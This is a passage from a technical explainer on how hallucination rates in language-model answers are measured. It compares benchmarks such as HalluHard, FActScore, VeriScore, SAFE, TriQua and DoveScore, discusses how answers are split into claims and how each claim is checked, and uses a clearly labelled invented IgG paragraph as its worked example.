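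Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from search results. GPT cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which probably explains some of the gap between the two models. A model can therefore lower its measured rate by citing sources that are easier to open.

Testers should turn search on or off to match the product they are evaluating. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT has search on by default, but that many programs built on its models don't use it.

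### Length, settings and sample size

Limiting the length of answers changes the number of errors per answer much more than the share of claims that are false, as Zhao and colleagues found with biographies written by GPT-4o. Without a limit, the results also reflect how long each model's answers tend to be. In CARE-MI, where models could write up to 2,048 tokens, the average answer length ranged from 2.2 to 6.8 sentences across models.

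Testers can correct for length afterwards. HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, gives points for meeting criteria, so longer answers have more chances to score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a deduction of 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Counting answers with at least one false claim instead puts longer answers at a disadvantage, because they have more chances to include one.

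HalluHard checks five randomly chosen claims from each answer, or all of them if there are fewer than five. Fan and colleagues say this makes models more comparable, since a model can improve its precision by writing less. The limit stops long answers from dominating the average, but a model that writes only a few safe claims still gets a low error rate, so the tester also has to measure factual recall.

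Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, made almost no difference. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the average for Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 59.6%. Reasoning had a larger effect on GPT-5.2, whose error rate on legal questions was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. For Opus 4.5, the rate stayed between 44% and 47% at every level of effort.

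The rise from low to medium effort in GPT-5.2 could be chance. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions in each subject except programming. Three answers per conversation and five claims per answer give at most 1,500 claims. If these were independent, a rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. Claims from one conversation share a topic, however, so they tend to be right or wrong together. This multiplies the variance by

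$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

where n is the number of claims per conversation, here 15, and ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of only 0.1 would widen the margin to about 3.6 points.

A tester can also ask the same question several times. With Q questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average error rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{QK}$$

where σ_q² is the variance between questions and σ_a² the variance between answers to the same question. If the tester can afford to check only a fixed number of answers, QK, the second term is fixed too, and asking more questions reduces the first. New questions are therefore a better use of the budget than repeats. Repeats are useful for a different purpose, which is to find out whether a model always makes the same mistake or makes up something new each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday.

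### From an exam item to a long answer

An exam item comes with an accepted correct answer, which makes it a convenient starting point. To build CARE-MI, Xiang and colleagues took questions from two collections based on China's medical licensing exam, including the one about IgG. They also used two medical knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as triples, such as (placenta previa, can lead to, antepartum hemorrhage). They kept items that matched a list of 238 terms related to maternity and infant care, which left 2,983 exam questions and 576 triples. They then turned these into test questions in five steps:

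1. **True statement.** Software combines the exam question with its correct answer to produce "The only immunoglobulin that can pass through the placenta and enter the fetus is IgG." Fixed rules handle the triples and the simplest exam questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo does the rest.
2. **False statement.** The software negates the true statement ("is not IgG") or, for exam items, replaces the answer with a wrong option ("is IgA").
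3. **Question.** ChatYuan, a Chinese language model, turns the true statement into a true/false question. For many exam items it also writes an open one, such as "Which immunoglobulin can pass through the placenta into the fetus?"
4. **Evidence.** A search program finds the three best-matching paragraphs in Chinese Wikipedia and three more in medical books.
5. **Review.** Two medical experts check that the question has no more than one correct answer and fits accepted medical knowledge, that the prepared answer is accurate and direct, and that the evidence supports it. A third expert settles disagreements.

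The first four steps produced 5,779 samples, with 3,526 true/false questions and 2,253 open questions. Of these, 1,624 passed the review with at least three useful paragraphs of evidence. Xiang and colleagues then removed 12 badly worded questions, leaving 1,612, or 28% of the original set.

A loss this large shows why machine-written questions need review before they are used. In a trial on one of the knowledge graphs, 79% of ChatYuan's questions were acceptable, slightly more than GPT-3.5-turbo's. The rest, about one in five, were unclear, were about something else or gave away the answer. These were 2023 models, and newer ones probably write better questions.

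The review may also have made the test easier. A fact with three supporting paragraphs is likely to be well documented, and models make fewer mistakes about such facts. The rule that each question must have one correct answer also excludes much of what parents want to know, such as how to get a baby to sleep. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't start from the questions parents ask most often, and that most of their questions require expert knowledge.

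### One grade for a whole answer

Xiang and colleagues gave each of seven models the question without examples or instructions. Three medical experts graded each answer's correctness from 0 to 1, and the grades were averaged. A grade above 0.75 meant the answer was generally correct, clear and direct. An answer graded between 0.5 and 0.75 addressed the question but contained some "non-rigorous content". An answer below 0.5 had several incorrect or incomplete claims, and below 0.25 the reader could not work out the correct answer from it.

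Of the seven models, GPT-4 had the highest average (0.867) and ChatGLM-6B the lowest (0.610). A human expert averaged 0.938 on a random sample of 200 of the questions. The expert could look things up but was advised to spend at most two minutes per question. The expert's average has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the gap with GPT-4 is probably real.

The mix of questions affects these averages, because the triples produced only true/false questions, on which the models did better. GPT-4 averaged 0.967 on questions from the knowledge graph that supplied most of the triples and 0.858 on those from the exam collection that includes the IgG question. A version of CARE-MI with more triples would have raised every model's average.

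GPT-4's score of 0.867 doesn't mean that 13% of its statements were false. The invented paragraph about IgG answers the exam question directly but contains two false claims. One expert might give it 0.8 for being generally correct, and another 0.6 for its mistakes. Neither grade would show that the paragraph gives a parent the false claim that the mother's antibodies last five years. A vague answer with no false claims could get the same grade.

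Because expert grading is expensive, Xiang and colleagues also trained a judge model to predict the grades. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the prepared true and false statements and the experts' grades for five of the models, then tested it on answers from the other two. Its grades had a correlation of 0.868 with the experts' when it could read the retrieved evidence, and 0.779 when it couldn't. With 0.5 as the dividing line between good and bad answers, it agreed with the experts on 89.8% of the answers, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common verdict.

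The test answers came from new models, but the judge had already seen the questions and their correct statements in training. The correlation therefore shows that the judge can grade another model on CARE-MI, but not that it can grade answers to new questions. The judge's grades also have the same limitation as the experts' grades, because each is one number for a whole answer.

### Why the low and high rates aren't like for like

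OpenAI's and HalluHard's results for GPT-5-thinking without search are the easiest to compare, because the model and search setting are the same. OpenAI's rates range from 1.1% to 3.7%. HalluHard's average of 64.8% includes programming, where the rate is the share of answers with at least one error. Without programming, the average is about 73%, roughly 20 times OpenAI's highest rate.

Part of the reason is that LongFact and FActScore mostly ask about subjects with plenty of online documentation, while HalluHard asks about court cases, guidelines and papers, some of them rarely cited. HalluHard also averages its results over three answers in a conversation.

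The definition of an error may matter even more. OpenAI's checker checked whether a claim was true, whereas HalluHard checks whether the cited source supports it. One of HalluHard's research questions is how survival analysis, a common statistical method, deals with incomplete observations. A model could explain this correctly and still fail because it cited the wrong year or a paper that doesn't contain the explanation. Under HalluHard's instructions for legal claims, a citation is wrong if any detail is wrong, and a claim is unsupported if the source supports only part of it. Claims without a citation don't count.

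Citing sources from memory is hard for these models. According to a *Nature* news report excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong in a separate test without internet access. HalluHard counts true claims with an unsuitable source together with false claims, so its rate doesn't measure how many statements were false.

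Errors by HalluHard's judge model are too rare to explain the gap. In a sample of more than 120 claims from research answers, its verdicts about content matched those of two human checkers 88% of the time, and the two checkers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. To find out how much of the gap comes from the questions, a tester would have to ask HalluHard's questions without requiring citations and check only whether the claims are true.

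The comparison with search is looser still, because it involves different models. OpenAI reports 0.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5-thinking on the public prompts. HalluHard's averages are 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking, although Fan and colleagues give both as about 30% in their introduction. The HalluHard figures are more relevant to a lawyer who needs every sentence to match its citation. For someone asking ChatGPT ordinary questions in 2025, OpenAI's 4.5% on user traffic was probably the closest estimate.

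### System cards since GPT-5

Newer system cards from OpenAI make this kind of comparison harder. The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, has no results for LongFact or FActScore. Its only test uses conversations in which people using earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use. The GPT-5.5 card, published in April, also included only this kind of test for hallucinations.

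Flagged conversations leave out errors that users didn't notice. They can also favor a new model, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT 5.5*. Suppose two models each get a different 5% of all questions wrong. If the test uses only questions that the older model gets wrong, the newer one will look far better even though the two are equally accurate. Running the older model again removes the mistakes it made by chance, but the test will still have too many questions on subjects where that model is weak.

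OpenAI sometimes publishes the percentage reduction in false claims without the underlying rates. The Verge (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than the GPT-5.3 version on questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations. A 52.5% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 19%, or from 2% to just under 1%.

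Error rates from two system cards may not be comparable even when they describe the same model. In the GPT-5 card, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were wrong on prompts like those of ChatGPT users. In the later GPT-5.2 card, that figure was 1.1%, according to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, a secondary report. Yet the share of the model's answers with a major error rose from 4.8% in the first card to 7.3% in the second. If the report is accurate, OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the model between the two cards. The 0.8% that Aigazine gives for GPT-5.2-thinking can therefore be compared with the 1.1% but not with the 4.5%.

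## Splitting an answer into claims

OpenAI's 4.5% for GPT-5-thinking is a share of claims, so it depends on how the checker divided the answers into claims. The invented paragraph about IgG has seven sentences and, by the count used so far, eight claims, six of them supported. Another tester could divide the same paragraph into ten claims, which would change the share that is supported.

### Why one verdict is not enough

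If a tester has to judge the whole IgG paragraph true or false, "false" gives it the same result as a paragraph in which everything is wrong, and "true" misses the error in the five-year claim. Min and colleagues illustrate this with two biographies, one with two thirds of its facts supported and the other with a tenth. Both score zero under a rule that every statement must be supported. Some researchers have added a "partly supported" verdict, but Min and colleagues object that it is subjective and that people may not agree on when to use it.

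Judging each sentence separately has the same problem on a smaller scale. The sentences in ChatGPT's 2023 biographies contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade biographies by five newer models against Wikipedia, once by sentence and once by claim. For GPT-4o, 79% of the claims were correct but only 53% of the sentences. The gap was 26 to 30 percentage points across the five models. A little of the gap may come from subjective statements, which the researchers excluded from the claims but not from the sentences.

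A tester can't use a formula to convert the share of correct claims into the share of error-free sentences. Sentences contained about five claims on average. If each of GPT-4o's claims had an independent 79% chance of being correct, about 31% of five-claim sentences would be free of errors (0.79⁵). The actual share of error-free sentences was much higher, probably because errors cluster in some sentences and many sentences have fewer than five claims.

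Verdicts on claims are also more consistent than verdicts on whole sentences. When GPT-4o regraded a sample, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of the claims and 82% to 85% of the sentences.

### How FActScore splits a biography

Min and colleagues call their unit an atomic fact, which they define as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. For FActScore, they produced these facts in three steps:

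1. They asked a model for a biography and took the reply as it was, leaving out replies in which the model declined to answer.
2. InstructGPT went through the text sentence by sentence and drafted a list of atomic facts. From "Transfer starts by the second trimester, and most of it happens in the third", it might draft "Transfer starts by the second trimester" and "Most of the transfer happens in the third trimester".
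3. A paid freelancer revised the draft. Other freelancers then checked the facts against Wikipedia.

This gave an average of 26 facts per biography for InstructGPT, 35 for ChatGPT and 41 for PerplexityAI, or slightly more than four per sentence for all three. Splitting and checking together cost about $4 per biography. To compare more models, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a model splits the text without human correction.

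Biographies are easy to split into claims because they consist mostly of names, dates and events. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives a harder example, the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting this into "Andrew Johnson was impeached" and "Impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct" loses the claim that the impeachment set a precedent, which is the part a reader would want to check.

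### Rewriting claims to stand alone

When a sentence is taken out of a paragraph, it can be unclear whom or what it is about. For example, FActScore's method extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. Someone who sees only this claim can't tell whose credits to look up.

After splitting an answer into claims, SAFE, the checking program published with the LongFact questions, asks a model to rewrite each claim, replacing vague references with names. A further step filters out claims that aren't relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4 took 35 minutes to process 100 claims this way, one at a time. At 2024 prices, the fixed instructions for the two extra steps cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting the answer's text.

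Their own method, VeriScore, splits and rewrites in one step. The model sees one marked sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after it, and writes claims from the marked sentence only. If the text answers a question, the model sees the question too. The IgG paragraph would come out roughly like this:

| Sentence in the answer | Stand-alone claims |
|---|---|
| IgG is the only antibody class that crosses the placenta. | No change needed |
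| It is also the largest antibody molecule. | IgG is the largest antibody molecule. |
| The neonatal Fc receptor carries it across. | The neonatal Fc receptor carries IgG across the placenta. |
| Transfer starts by the second trimester, and most of it happens in the third. | The transfer of IgG to the fetus starts by the second trimester. Most of the transfer of IgG to the fetus happens in the third trimester. |
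| At term, the baby's IgG level is about equal to the mother's or higher. | No change needed |
| The mother's IgG then protects the baby for about five years. | The mother's IgG protects the baby for about five years after birth. |
| After birth, IgA arrives in breast milk. | No change needed |

Suppose the splitter had left the second sentence as "It is the largest antibody molecule". A search for these words will probably turn up pages about IgM, which is the largest. A checker that resolves "it" to IgM will mark the claim as supported, and the paragraph's score will rise from 6 to 7 out of 8. A lost subject can also lower the score. "The neonatal Fc receptor carries it across" is true of IgG, but a checker that can't resolve "it" may find no support, which would lower the score from 6 to 5 out of 8.

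### Keeping only claims that can be checked

Answers also contain advice, opinions and examples. FActScore's splitter turns all of these into claims, which a checker will usually mark as unsupported. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with any details of time, place or circumstance needed to identify it, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California".

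If the IgG answer ended with "Ask your midwife if you have any worries", a splitter that keeps everything would count this harmless advice as a ninth claim. No reference work could support it, so the share of supported claims would fall from 75% to 67%. VeriScore would skip the sentence.

VeriScore's rule can miss errors in medical answers, where advice is often the most important part. "You can wait with the first vaccinations" is advice, but it is based on a false belief about how long the mother's antibodies last. A tester who uses the rule on medical answers should also have the splitter extract the factual assumptions behind any advice.

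The rule removes more from some kinds of text than from others. GPT-4's biographies had about 2.1 checkable claims per sentence, its replies to ordinary ChatGPT prompts had about 0.9, and its short stories had 0.03, or about one per story.

Counting irrelevant claims can change a comparison between models. Min and colleagues' checkers labelled some facts as irrelevant because they had nothing to do with the biography's subject or depended on an earlier unsupported fact. The published scores count these facts in the total but not as supported. Without them, PerplexityAI's score would rise from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%. PerplexityAI's lead would grow from 13 points to about 21 because it often copied unrelated search results into its biographies.

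Song and colleagues compared VeriScore's splitting with SAFE's by showing three people the claims that each method had extracted from 120 texts of eight kinds, including encyclopedia articles, stories and forum posts. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and 19 of those preferences were slight. They complained that SAFE extracted personal remarks, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV", and trivial statements, such as "3.2 is a number".

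The comparison favored VeriScore in two ways. Song and colleagues asked the raters to choose the list with the most checkable content and the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. To save time and money, they also left out SAFE's relevance step, which might have removed some of the claims the raters disliked. But the raters also clearly preferred VeriScore's lists for biographies, where there is little uncheckable content to remove, so its advantage probably isn't due only to the setup.

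### How finely to cut

SAFE's splitter turned one statement about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four claims, so the statement counts four times if it is true. The claims were that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

The same can happen to the claim that the neonatal Fc receptor carries IgG across the placenta. A splitter that divides claims too finely might produce "The neonatal Fc receptor is a receptor", "The neonatal Fc receptor carries IgG" and "IgG crosses the placenta". The first is true by definition, and the last repeats part of the answer's opening sentence. All three are true, so the paragraph now has 8 supported claims out of 10.

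| How the splitter handles the paragraph | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight stand-alone claims | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| "It is the largest antibody molecule", read as IgM | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| "The neonatal Fc receptor carries it across", no support found | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| One true claim cut into three | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Whole sentences | 5 of 7 | 71% |

A developer who knew the splitter's habits could use this to raise a model's score by padding its answers with trivial claims.

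For *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), three of the paper's authors rated claims from 25 answers without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's claims covered nearly everything in the answers, but almost every list contained overlapping claims. Some claims were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

Magomere and colleagues also measured how splitting affects the final verdict on a sentence or answer, using F1, a score lowered by both missed errors and false alarms. When the same small Llama model did the splitting, FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and an F1 of 65.5%, while VeriScore's produced 8.3 claims and an F1 of 69.8%. A version of the model that they had trained for the task produced 8.1 claims and an F1 of 71.8%.

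Splitting too little also caused problems. A method that made only 1.7 claims per text had an F1 of 65.9%. It recognised only 8% of the long Microsoft Copilot replies that people had labelled as unsupported. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search for a long, mixed claim is less likely to find the evidence against its one false part.

### How accurate the splitting is

A current model rarely misstates an answer when splitting it into claims. In a study by Bouchard and colleagues, two of the researchers compared 410 claims extracted by Gemini 2.5 Flash with the 15 answers they came from. They found that 409 (99.8%) were faithful to the answer, though 13 of those (3.2% of all the claims) couldn't be understood on their own. The model missed only three claims.

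A false claim such as "IgG is the largest antibody molecule" would pass this audit because the answer does make it. The texts were also easy to split, since they were biographies and collections of facts about subjects such as chemical elements and mountains. The audit didn't count trivial or overlapping claims, which Magomere and colleagues' raters often found in FActScore's lists.

The 15 answers contained 13 unclear claims, almost one per answer. If the checker got all of them wrong in the same direction, the measured error rate would be off by about three percentage points. That hardly matters when the measured rate is 30%. But GPT-5-thinking and GPT-4o both had error rates of about 1% on LongFact, so a few unclear claims could change which model looks better.

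### TriQua: partial credit for a claim

VeriScore's longer claims are easier to look up, but one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. If an answer says that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in California in 1995, it gets no credit for the founder or the place because the year is wrong.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, August 2026) proposes keeping the details attached to each fact but scoring them separately. A model writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and adds qualifiers for details such as time or place. The five-year claim would become (mother's IgG, protects, baby) with the qualifier (duration, about five years). The checker gets the complete fact and marks which part is wrong. Here the basic fact counts as supported and the duration as unsupported, so the claim gets half credit. If the same qualifier appears in several facts, it counts only once.

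Liu and colleagues tested this on the 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already split into claims and checked for FActScore. Across five models, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. They describe this as a 4% to 10% reduction in error, but it is less than one percentage point in every case.

The human scores also depend on how FActScore splits text, which favors methods that split it about as finely. This may explain part of TriQua's advantage. With one of the five models, TriQua extracted about 36 basic facts and qualifiers per biography before removing repeats, close to the 35 facts in the human lists. VeriScore extracted about 23 claims. When Liu and colleagues gave each TriQua fact and its qualifiers a single verdict, the average difference rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points.

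TriQua seems to stay closer to the text than VeriScore on harder subjects. On answers to LongFact questions, two judge models rated 98% to 99% of TriQua's facts as following from the answer, compared with 96% to 97% of VeriScore's. Liu and colleagues report that VeriScore sometimes added context that wasn't in the answer. But more of VeriScore's claims could stand alone, at 97% to 98% compared with 94% to 95% for TriQua.

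For short claims, not splitting worked best. When Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence, a large Qwen model had an F1 of 86.2% judging each claim whole, 85.9% with TriQua and 83.6% with VeriScore. A smaller Qwen model lost about four points with TriQua, mainly because one part marked wrong made the whole claim fail. Splitting may be more useful when the checker has to search for evidence, which this test didn't cover.

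### ElementCheck: splitting only complicated sentences

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), another proposal from August 2026, keeps most sentences whole. A model first discards sentences that can't be checked and lists which people, things or dates each remaining sentence connects. Each sentence's connections form a small network. If short paths (at most three steps) link everything in the network, the checker judges the whole sentence. If the network is in separate pieces or has longer paths, the checker judges each connection, then rewrites any that remain uncertain as fuller claims and searches again.

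To test the method, the researchers used an earlier dataset in which people had extracted and checked claims. GPT-5.1 matched the claims to the sentences they came from, which produced 5,020 sentences with verdicts from 380 answers. Two people who reviewed 500 matches agreed with 97.4% and 95.2% of them.

The main results are accuracy multiplied by the share of sentences that received a verdict. On this score, ElementCheck beat VeriScore by 5 to 21 points, depending on the model that ran them. The score favors methods that keep sentences whole, because the researchers had to match VeriScore's claims back to sentences and counted a sentence as missed if no claim was similar enough.

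A fairer comparison uses the 2,468 sentences for which both methods and a third, FastFact, gave a verdict, and averages the accuracy for supported, refuted and undecided sentences, so guessing would score 33%. With GPT-4o mini, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%. When the task was only to decide whether a sentence was supported, they scored about the same, at 73.8% and 74.4%. ElementCheck is therefore better at telling a refuted sentence from one that lacks evidence, but no better at finding the supported ones.

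ElementCheck also needed fewer model calls and searches than VeriScore, averaging 26 calls and 21 searches per answer compared with 45 and 34. But its verdicts are less detailed. A sentence with four true claims and one false one counts as wrong, which brings back the problem that atomic facts were meant to solve. Testers therefore can't calculate a claim-level error rate from these verdicts.

### True claims that add up to a false story

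All these methods assume that an answer is true if each of its parts is true. Suppose the IgG answer had said, "IgA arrives in breast milk, which is why the baby's IgG level at term is about equal to the mother's." Both halves are true, but the first does not explain the second, because the IgG reached the baby through the placenta before birth. If the splitter drops "which is why", the answer still scores two supported claims out of two.

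Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from such cases. They began with 1,303 summaries of book passages and television episodes. GPT-4o mini listed the events in each summary, software shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story in the shuffled order. In the paper's example, Mike hits Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes to the movies with John. The false version puts her date with John first, which suggests that Mike was reacting to it.

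Each summary has four false versions. In the easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of all pairs of events are in the wrong order, and in the hardest, 5% to 15% are. Two people checked 200 of the false versions and found that at least 96% at each level of difficulty had a changed meaning and at least 98% kept the original events.

Zheng and colleagues used AUC-ROC (also called AUROC) to measure how well existing methods could tell true summaries from false ones. Here, it is the chance that a method gives a true summary a higher score than a false one, and guessing gives 50%.

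| Method | AUC-ROC, average of four levels |
|---|---|
| FActScore, run with GPT-4o mini | 50.5% |
| ROUGE-1 | 54.0% |
| AlignScore, which checks sentence by sentence | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, judging the whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, the researchers' own method | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than chance, as expected, since the true and false versions contain the same facts. The best existing method scored below 65%. The comparison didn't include the strongest models of 2025 and 2026, and a larger model that reads the whole text may do better. The stories are also artificial, so the results don't show how often chatbots mislead people this way.

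DoveScore adds the order of events to the check. It divides a text into events and descriptions and checks each one against the source. It then puts the supported events in order twice, once as the answer presents them and once as the source does. With n supported events, the order score is

$$S_{\text{order}} = 1 - \frac{\text{pairs in a different order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

and the final score is

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \cdot S_{\text{events}} \cdot S_{\text{order}} + (1-\alpha)\cdot S_{\text{descriptions}}$$

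where α is the share of the facts that are events, and S_events and S_descriptions are the shares of each kind that are supported. If the story about Amy also describes her as beautiful, it has three events and one description, all supported. Two of the three pairs of events are reversed, so the order score is 1/3 and the DoveScore is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 = 0.5. FActScore would give it 1.

DoveScore gains 15 points over FActScore but only one point over asking GPT-4o mini to judge the whole text. At the hardest level, it did slightly worse than that simpler method (57.9% compared with 58.6%). It also needs extra model calls to sort the events, in addition to those for splitting and checking. The order of events is rarely the issue in an explanation like the IgG paragraph, so a better remedy there is to keep the link as a separate claim. Magomere and colleagues do something like this by instructing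 the model to list causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence before it writes the claims. But their splitter is given only two sentences on either side, so it may miss a misleading connection between distant parts of an answer.

### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee showed in 2024 that a model can also combine true facts about two people with the same name into one biography. Suppose one Maria Silva was born in Lisbon in 1950 and another won a chemistry prize in 2010. A biography that says both things about "Maria Silva" describes no real person, but a checker will find evidence for each claim. Replacing "she" with "Maria Silva" doesn't help, because the name fits both women. Chiang and Lee proposed a variant of FActScore that accounts for which person each fact is about.

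Another approach is to add a detail that identifies the person, such as "Maria Silva, the chemist born in Lisbon in 1950". Liu and colleagues describe two systems, Molecular Facts and DnDScore, that add such details in a separate step after splitting. This requires more model calls and makes the claims longer. If the birthplace is wrong, every claim that includes it may also be judged false, even if the rest of the claim is true.

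## Checking each claim

After splitting an answer into claims, a tester still has to judge whether each one is true. The tester can look for published evidence, set tasks whose correct answers software can calculate, or ask the model the same question several times and see which claims it repeats. Published evidence is the most common choice because it works for ordinary questions, but the verdict then depends on the source as well as the claim.

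### Wikipedia passages and a true-or-false question

The automatic version of FActScore, by Min and colleagues, checks each claim in three steps:

1. A search program finds the Wikipedia passages that best match the claim.
2. The software puts these passages in front of the claim, adds "True or False?" and gives the whole text to a judge model.
3. The software compares the probabilities that the judge gives to "True" and "False". If the judge's developer doesn't reveal them, it looks for either word in the reply.

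Min and colleagues tried several versions of this on the biographies people had already checked. The table shows the share of claims each version marked as supported, so the best version is the one closest to the first row.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
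| Small LLaMA model with passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| The same, plus a word-by-word check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

When ChatGPT had no passages to consult, it accepted almost twice as many of InstructGPT's claims as people did. The word-by-word check hides each token of the claim in turn and calculates how likely the original token is. A claim counts as supported only if it passes both tests.

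The error rate of less than 2% in the paper's abstract is the gap between the automatic score and the human one, not the share of wrong verdicts. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel each other out in the score. Judging each claim by coin toss gives a score only 7.5 points away from the human score for InstructGPT, which is closer than the small LLaMA model gets with passages alone. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than LLaMA did, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, so fewer of them cancelled out.

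No single version was the most accurate for all three systems. The version with the word-by-word check came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues advise running both this version and the one that uses ChatGPT with passages on any new model, and reporting how closely their results correlate.

### What "not supported" covers

To see what "not supported" means in practice, Min and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen claims by PerplexityAI that human checkers had marked as not supported:

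| Reason for the verdict | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the claim | 13 | The fighter Glover Teixeira became a US citizen in 2023 (Wikipedia: 2020) |
| Wikipedia doesn't mention it | 7 | The actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated to charities |
| The claim is an opinion | 5 | A journalist's praise of Chadwick Boseman |
| The checker made a mistake | 3 | Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* |
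| The claim is irrelevant | 1 | Little information about Arbore is available |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 1 | Sajid Nadiadwala won several awards for the film *Kick* |

Wikipedia directly contradicted fewer than half of these claims. With only 30 cases, that share is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, but "not supported" clearly doesn't mean "false".

A claim's absence from a source is stronger evidence against it when the source would normally include it. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. That is fairly strong evidence against the claim, because such pages usually list notable roles. The lack of any mention of charity donations on Kang Ji-hwan's page is weaker evidence, because he may well have donated without anyone adding it. In Arbore's case, the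 evidence was on the newspaper's page instead of his own, and the checker missed it.

A checker who found only the sentence about awards on the Wikipedia page would have marked the false claim about *Kick* as supported. The sentence says there were several awards, but the news article it cites doesn't support this, and a table on the same page lists only one.

### One false claim in SAFE

SAFE searches Google instead of Wikipedia. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a mother's antibodies protect her baby, and the answer includes the claim that the mother's IgG protects the baby for about five years after birth. SAFE would handle it roughly like this (the queries and results are invented):

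1. **Relevance.** A model decides whether the claim helps to answer the question. This one does. SAFE would drop an irrelevant claim here.
2. **First search.** The model writes a query, such as "how long do maternal antibodies last in infants". A search service returns titles, links and short extracts, called snippets. One says that protection lasts for the first few months.
3. **More searches.** The model reads the results and writes another query, perhaps "maternal IgG child five years". It can search up to five times in all.
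4. **Verdict.** The model reasons through the snippets and should conclude that they don't support the claim.

The second query could also turn up a snippet about children who "still had protective antibodies at age five". The full page might explain that the children had made these antibodies themselves after vaccination, but SAFE reads only the snippet. Fan and colleagues, who developed HalluHard, point out that ambiguous wording in a snippet can make a false claim look supported. A true claim can also fail the check if its evidence is in a table, footnote or later section.

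### SAFE compared with crowd workers

Jerry Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, tested it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) on about 16,000 facts that crowd workers had already checked for FActScore. SAFE's verdict matched the crowd workers' on 72% of them. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, the developers judged SAFE to be right in 76. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human checking.

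The 76% figure is based on the developers' own verdicts, which they reached by looking up the 100 claims on the web. Sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about 8 percentage points. The sample included only claims on which SAFE and the crowd workers disagreed, so it can't show how often they agreed on a wrong verdict.

The crowd workers and SAFE also used different evidence. Min and colleagues had told the workers to rely on English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. If a true claim was missing from Wikipedia, a worker who followed the instructions would reject it and SAFE might accept it, and the developers would then count this as a win for SAFE. Such disagreements reflect Wikipedia's coverage more than the quality of either side's reasoning. They may also be common, since pairs of workers who checked the same claims against Wikipedia agreed 88% to 96% of the time, while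 SAFE agreed with the workers 72% of the time.

If the 76% holds for all the disagreements, SAFE was right and the crowd workers wrong on about 21% of the facts, and the reverse was true on at most 7%. That would be a large advantage for a tester who wants to know what the web as a whole supports, but it doesn't show that SAFE would be more accurate than a person with the same search engine.

### FaStfact: fewer searches and whole pages

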